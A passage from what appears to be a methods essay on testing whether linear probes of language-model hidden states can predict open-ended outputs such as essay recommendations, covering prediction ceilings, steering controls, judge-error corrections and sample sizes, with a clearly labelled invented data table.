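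Adding an instruction to the prompt can affect how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred only weakly to factual statements when the model saw the statements alone. When the prompt also told the model to assess their truth, the average AUROC was 0.96. The instruction about form should therefore come before the page of facts, and every prompt should end with the same words so that the probe reads the hidden state at the same token. Control prompts with irrelevant instructions would show how much the extra wording matters.

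### Separating length from variety

The five forms differ in both length and the number of acceptable responses. A further set of prompts has to vary these separately:

| | Few acceptable responses | Many acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Answer "library" or "buses" | Recommend one of them in a sentence |
| Long | Copy out the page of facts, then answer "library" or "buses" | Write an essay as long as that page, then recommend one |

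Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt does well, relative to the ceiling, when the model copies the page but badly when it writes an essay. Distance between the probe and the recommendation can't alone explain the difference, because the recommendation comes equally late in both cases.

Rewording a prompt to encourage variety is not a substitute for this. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Their most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent. But the rewordings also changed the typical response length, to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original.

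### Measuring how varied the responses are

Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, one of the largest collections of this kind, and repeatedly sampled responses to 100 of them. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request usually exceeded 0.8, and it exceeded 0.9 in about 44 per cent of cases. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8.

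If models repeat themselves this much, the ceiling for many properties of open-ended text may be high. But text similarity is a poor guide to the ceiling for any particular property, because two essays can share nearly every sentence and still end with opposite recommendations. Similarity scores also exaggerate agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses expressing different ideas to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8.

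It is more informative to label what each response contains. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the responses compared time to a river. They summarised the labels with an effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of idea i. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2, and two ideas with shares of 90 and 10 per cent give about 1.4. The effective number for time metaphors was 6.23 over all the responses but only 1.86 over those that gave a single metaphor, because some models offered several metaphors to choose from. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures variety with a small model that classifies two responses as functionally the same or different.

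These measures would describe how open-ended each form is in practice, but the ceiling on prediction has to be calculated from the target. If 45 of 50 essays recommend the library in one case and 5 of 50 do in another, the recommendation is highly predictable in both cases, even if the essays vary widely.

### Models and samples

The models should come from one family and have the same kind of training. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the smallest may not write coherent essays. Using many sizes helps. When Wu and Wei fitted their scaling law to six sizes, it predicted the next model's probe error to within 0.02 in 10 of 12 cases (83 per cent), compared with 72 per cent overall.

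A reasonable starting point would be 2,000 training cases with five responses each and 400 test cases with 50 responses each. That makes 30,000 responses for each combination of form and model, or 750,000 for five forms and five models. All versions of a case must be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the town.

The researchers would read hidden states at the end of the prompt and again after fixed numbers of tokens or turns. Reading them at a fixed fraction of the finished response would leak information about its final length, because the position depends on that length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one predictor of agent failure had an AUROC of 0.63 when applied a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when applied after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

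### The comparisons

The researchers would fit the frozen probe on the yes/no prompts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a small version of this test, which applied truth probes fitted on plain statements to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The researchers would then refit a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for each form, using the same number of training cases each time. They should choose layers using only the training cases.

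Researchers should also fit probes to shuffled labels to check for memorisation. Merzouk and colleagues did this with a probe that predicts the number of tokens remaining. Its error with shuffled labels was about 67 tokens, close to the 70 from always guessing the best single number. With the true labels, the error was 34.5 tokens.

The text-only baselines should include a language model trained to predict the recommendation from the prompt. Some cases should have misleading wording, such as a page that praises the library at length while its figures favour the buses. Such wording made a large difference in *Structured but Silent* (2026), which used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and three text-only classifiers to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probes got every label right 94 per cent of the time and the classifiers 83 to 86 per cent. On 220 requests with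 misleading wording, the figures were 60 per cent for the probes and 36 to 39 per cent for the classifiers.

Steering needs a comparison with random directions, and the kind of random direction matters. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered Qwen3-14B with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. They compared it with 960 random directions, and scaled every push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The real direction changed the model's preference between two answers by 4.23:

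| Kind of random direction | Effect that 95 per cent stayed below | Directions (out of 320) with a larger effect than the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the space of hidden states | 2.35 | 0 |
| Within the eight dimensions where hidden states vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples, with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

Comparing the real direction only with arbitrary ones would have made it look more special than it was. The label-swapping test makes it look less special, because a quarter of the directions from that test had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, so some of their effect was probably the real direction's effect.

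Steering results also depend on the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects relative to five random directions of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer coding and about zero when the coding was reversed. A direction that only makes the word "yes" more likely would pass a steering test on the yes/no form, so steering has to be tested on the essays too.

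Activation patching would be a separate check. The researchers could take a hidden state from a case where the model usually recommends the buses, insert it into a case where the model usually recommends the library, and compare the effect with that of inserting hidden states from randomly chosen cases.

### From results to conclusions

These are the main patterns that could appear in the raw and normalised scores as the output becomes more open-ended:

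| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The raw score falls with the ceiling, and the normalised score holds | Sampling decides more of the outcome, and nothing broke |
| The frozen probe's normalised score falls, and the refit linear probe's holds | The direction moved |
| The refit linear probe's normalised score falls, and the nonlinear probe's holds | The information is still there, but a linear probe can no longer read it |
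| Both refit probes' normalised scores fall at the end of the prompt and recover during the response | The model works out the outcome as it writes |
| The refit probes do no better than the text-only baseline | The probes add nothing to what the text shows |
| The linear probe's normalised score holds, but steering and patching do no better than their random controls | The information is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it |

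Several of these can be true at once. To test for recovery during a response, the researchers have to estimate a new ceiling at each reading point by restarting the model from that point many times. If the accuracy of both refit probes stays low throughout, the information could be in a layer or position the researchers didn't read, or the probes may have had too few training cases.

The experiment would test the effect of model size by comparing the gap in normalised score between yes/no answers and essays across models of different sizes. If the gap is wider in larger models, the relation weakens with scale. A lower score on essays at every size would not be enough to show this.

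*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a real example in which a probe's score fell but the relation did not break down. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer had to infer how much the true effect varied between them. A probe predicted a quantity that depends on this variation. When Garg changed the simulated data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the transformer's error rose at least twelvefold. But the best possible R², which Garg could calculate exactly, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

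Garg also subtracts the score of a simple baseline that uses only part of the input or a surface description of it:

share of headroom = (probe's score − baseline's score) / (ceiling − baseline's score)

In this example, the baseline's score rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the headroom went from 78 to 82 per cent.

Leaving out the baseline can make a larger model look better than it is. Garg re-examined published probes that predict the location of places in New York City from their names. The R² was 0.22 for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.36 for one with 70 billion. A baseline that used only short strings of letters in the names scored 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so the larger model's probe was not clearly better than the baseline. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for most of the published language-model probes and set it to 1. When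 a probe predicts a model's own future output, repeated sampling can be used to estimate the ceiling.

### An invented data set

The following AUROCs are invented. They cover a small and a large model from one family and three of the five forms, with all probes reading the end of the prompt:

| Model | Form | Ceiling | Text-only baseline | Frozen linear | Refit linear | Refit nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
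| Small | Yes/no | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Small | Essay | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Small | Many-turn | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Large | Yes/no | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Large | Essay | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Large | Many-turn | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The relation does not break down in the small model, although it appears to in both models when judged by the frozen probe's raw scores. Almost all of the fall in the small model's raw scores comes from the lower ceiling. The refit linear probe has a normalised score of 80 per cent on all three forms; on essays, for example, this is (0.66 − 0.5) / (0.70 − 0.5). The frozen probe does only slightly worse, at 70 to 80 per cent.

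On the large model's essays, the frozen probe has a normalised score of only 27 per cent, while the refit linear probe scores 87 per cent, so the direction that predicts the output has changed. The refit probe also captures (0.76 − 0.63) / (0.80 − 0.63), or 76 per cent, of the headroom above the text-only baseline. A developer could keep using a linear probe but would have to fit it on essays.

On the large model's many-turn task, by contrast, the refit linear probe and the text-only baseline both have a normalised score of 48 per cent, and the nonlinear probe reaches only 52. The prompt determines much more of the outcome than any of the three can predict. Suppose that after five turns the ceiling is 0.84 and a refit linear probe scores 0.80, or 88 per cent after normalising. That would mean the model had worked out most of its recommendation during the conversation. But if the text-only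 baseline scores 0.79 at that point, a monitor gains almost nothing from the hidden states.

Suppose also that steering along the probe's direction changes the recommendation in 30 per cent of the large model's essays, and that no random direction changes it in more than 10 per cent. In the small model, steering changes it in 6 per cent, and many random directions do the same. This is evidence that the probe's direction affects the large model's recommendation, but not that it affects the small model's, even though the small model's probe predicts well. In this invented family, as models get larger, frozen probes become less reliable on essays and refit probes become more reliable.

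### How many cases and responses?

Tasks with low ceilings require more data because the same error in the probe's AUROC changes its normalised score more. In the invented many-turn task for the small model, where the ceiling is only 0.10 above guessing, an error of 0.02 changes the score by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 on the yes/no form. Fifty responses to one prompt also share a single hidden state at the end of the prompt, so they are not 50 independent tests of the probe. To estimate uncertainty, researchers should resample whole cases with all their responses, much as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resampled whole tasks.

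A good probe can appear inaccurate if it is tested against too few responses per case. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated how often a model solves each problem from 50 attempts for smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B. A problem that the model solves 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of five successes out of five, so it will often get the same label as one the model always solves. As more reasoning moves success rates towards 100 per cent, more problems share that label. This may partly explain why the probe's rank correlation with success fell as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer.

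Predicting which run of the same task will succeed is even more demanding, because only tasks with both successes and failures are informative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 such tasks for one model, enough to reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting an AUROC of 0.527, half as far above chance, would take about 570 of them. With ten attempts per task, only 35 to 41 per cent of their tasks had mixed outcomes. A new experiment would therefore need around 1,400 to 1,600 tasks, or roughly 15,000 runs per model, and could start with just two model sizes.

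### Errors in judging long text

Software can read the recommendation from a yes/no answer, a multiple-choice letter or a submitted form. Essays need a person or another language model to judge them, and model judges make many mistakes on long text. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared model judges with experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. One task was to decide whether a long solution reached the right answer. A reference answer helped greatly:

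| Judge | Correct verdicts without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 82% |

References helped less consistently with broader judgements, such as which of two research reports was better. Newer judges may do better, but the results favour asking a narrow question. "Does this essay recommend repairing the library?" is likely to produce fewer errors than "How strongly does this essay support the library?" Jiang and colleagues found that model judges match human ratings less well on responses that divide human raters, which is another reason to avoid ratings of quality.

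If the judge's error rates are known, there is a standard correction for the share of essays that recommend the library. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

corrected share = (measured share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of library essays that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ is that share for the other essays. Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.8 and 60 per cent of the essays are library essays. The judge will label 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 per cent as library essays, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60 per cent. With a poor judge, the denominator is close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. When *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to judges' accuracies, 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100 per cent.

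Purely random errors in the judge's labels move the probe's AUROC and the ceiling towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the normalised score stays the same, provided both are calculated from those labels. Systematic errors don't cancel, and can distort the comparison between probes. If the judge labels praise as a recommendation, for example, a probe that detects upcoming praise could score better than one that detects the recommendation.

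The judge's errors may also differ between models, for instance if larger models hedge more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such differences can bias comparisons, and that corrections become unstable when people have checked only a few examples. People should therefore check a separate sample of essays for each model size. If q₁ is 0.9, an estimate from 100 library essays would typically be off by 3 percentage points.

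Luo and colleagues had this problem when they judged the effects of steering on free text. Their automatic judge had a macro-F1 of only 0.562 against human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they treated its comparisons with random directions as descriptive only.

### Unfinished responses and closed models

A length limit removes the responses most relevant to open-ended generation, as it did in Merzouk and colleagues' study. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues lost 61 of 203 mixed-outcome tasks for one of their models when they excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory.

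The simplest remedy is to set a length limit that very few responses reach. Otherwise, researchers can report the range of possible results. Suppose 15 per cent of essays are unfinished and 60 per cent of the finished ones recommend the library. The true share is then between 51 per cent, if none of the unfinished essays would have recommended it, and 66 per cent, if all of them would have. Researchers can also calculate the probe's score under both assumptions. A finished essay with no clear recommendation should have its own label, because dropping it would overstate how often the model makes a clear recommendation.

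Outside researchers can run the experiment only on models whose weights are available. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could not probe most public records of agents' runs because they had no access to the model that produced them. Feeding the text to a different, open model would not solve this, because that model's hidden states show only what can be inferred from the text. The developers of closed models could run the same prompts and publish the scores and ceilings without releasing the weights.

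A trend measured on smaller open models could overestimate how well probes will work on the largest models if the outcomes of stronger models' runs are harder to predict by any method. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that visible features of a run predicted failure less well for more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. However, these predictors did not use hidden states, and the models differed in more than capability.
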